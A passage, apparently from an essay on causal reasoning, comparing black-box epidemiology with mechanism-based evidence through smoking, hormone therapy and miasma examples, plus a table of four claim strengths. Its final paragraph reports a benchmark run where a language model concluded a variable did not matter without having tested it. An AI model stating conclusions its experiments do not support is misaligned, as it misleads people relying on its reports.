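Epidemiologists have argued over "black-box epidemiology", which links an exposure to a disease without showing how one leads to the other. In 1994 Petr Skrabanek attacked it for producing doubtful risk factors, while David Savitz defended it as a way to prevent disease before anyone understands the mechanism. The history of smoking research supports Savitz's view. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, more than forty years before biologists showed that a chemical from tobacco smoke damages a particular gene at the places where lung tumours often have mutations.

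Hormone treatment after the menopause supports Skrabanek's caution. Women who took hormones had much less heart disease than women who did not, but in 2002 a large randomised trial of one common combination found about 29% more heart disease among those who received it. Doctors already had a plausible mechanism for a benefit, because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, so requiring one would not have prevented the mistake.

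McCormick gives the example of miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them up did improve health, so someone deciding whether to drain a cesspit could do well with the wrong theory. But the theory was a bad guide to contaminated water that looked and smelled clean, which only germ theory gives a reason to boil.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a cause in medicine normally takes both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism. This requirement seems too strict for the claim that a treatment works, which a good trial can support on its own. Knowing the mechanism is more useful for deciding whether the result will hold for other patients and which other treatments might work.

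### Four claims and the evidence for them

People can base claims of very different strength on the same fitted model. One example is a model fitted to the records of adult patients who took a drug.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction within the tested range | 70% of similar adults who take the drug will recover | New cases from the same source, and enough of them to reveal rare failures |
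| Prediction beyond the tested range | The drug will work as well in children | Results from children, or independent support for an assumption that links them to adults |
| Effect of an intervention | Giving the drug to all these adults would raise recovery from 40% to 60% | A randomised trial, or records combined with sound knowledge of why some patients got the drug |
| Actual mechanism | The drug works by blocking a certain enzyme | Measurements of the parts, or interventions on them, that would have come out differently under rival mechanisms |

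Even the first claim assumes that nothing important has changed. The fitted Phillips curve failed at an inflation rate within the range of its data because expectations of inflation had changed. The second claim needs more support than past success, as Wien's law showed. It is more convincing if the model has already passed tests in conditions far from those used to fit it.

The third claim holds only for the intervention that somebody tested. In the inflation example, a surprise rise to 4% lowers unemployment for a year. An economist who tested many such surprises would measure that effect correctly and still be wrong about a permanent rise. The fourth claim requires more evidence than finding an enzyme that the drug blocks. Researchers could also show that the drug does not help patients whose enzyme is already inactive, and that blocking the enzyme another way has the same effect.

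The stronger claims let a researcher answer more kinds of question, but they do not always improve predictions. Meteorologists know the laws governing the air and still cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next month. A researcher also does not have to establish the four claims in order, since a trial can show that a drug works even if nobody can predict which patients will recover.

McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that single it out, test it in a way that could distinguish it from its rivals, or describe the rivals that remain. He worries especially about language models, which can turn many compatible explanations into one fluent story, though he accepts that people do this too. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which tests language models by having them experiment on simulated worlds, gives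 an example. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, had to find a law of gravity in which the acceleration depended on a property called p₂. None of its experiments varied p₂ while holding the other relevant quantities fixed. It concluded that p₂ made no difference and left it out of the law, but its experiments only justified reporting that it had not tested p₂ separately.
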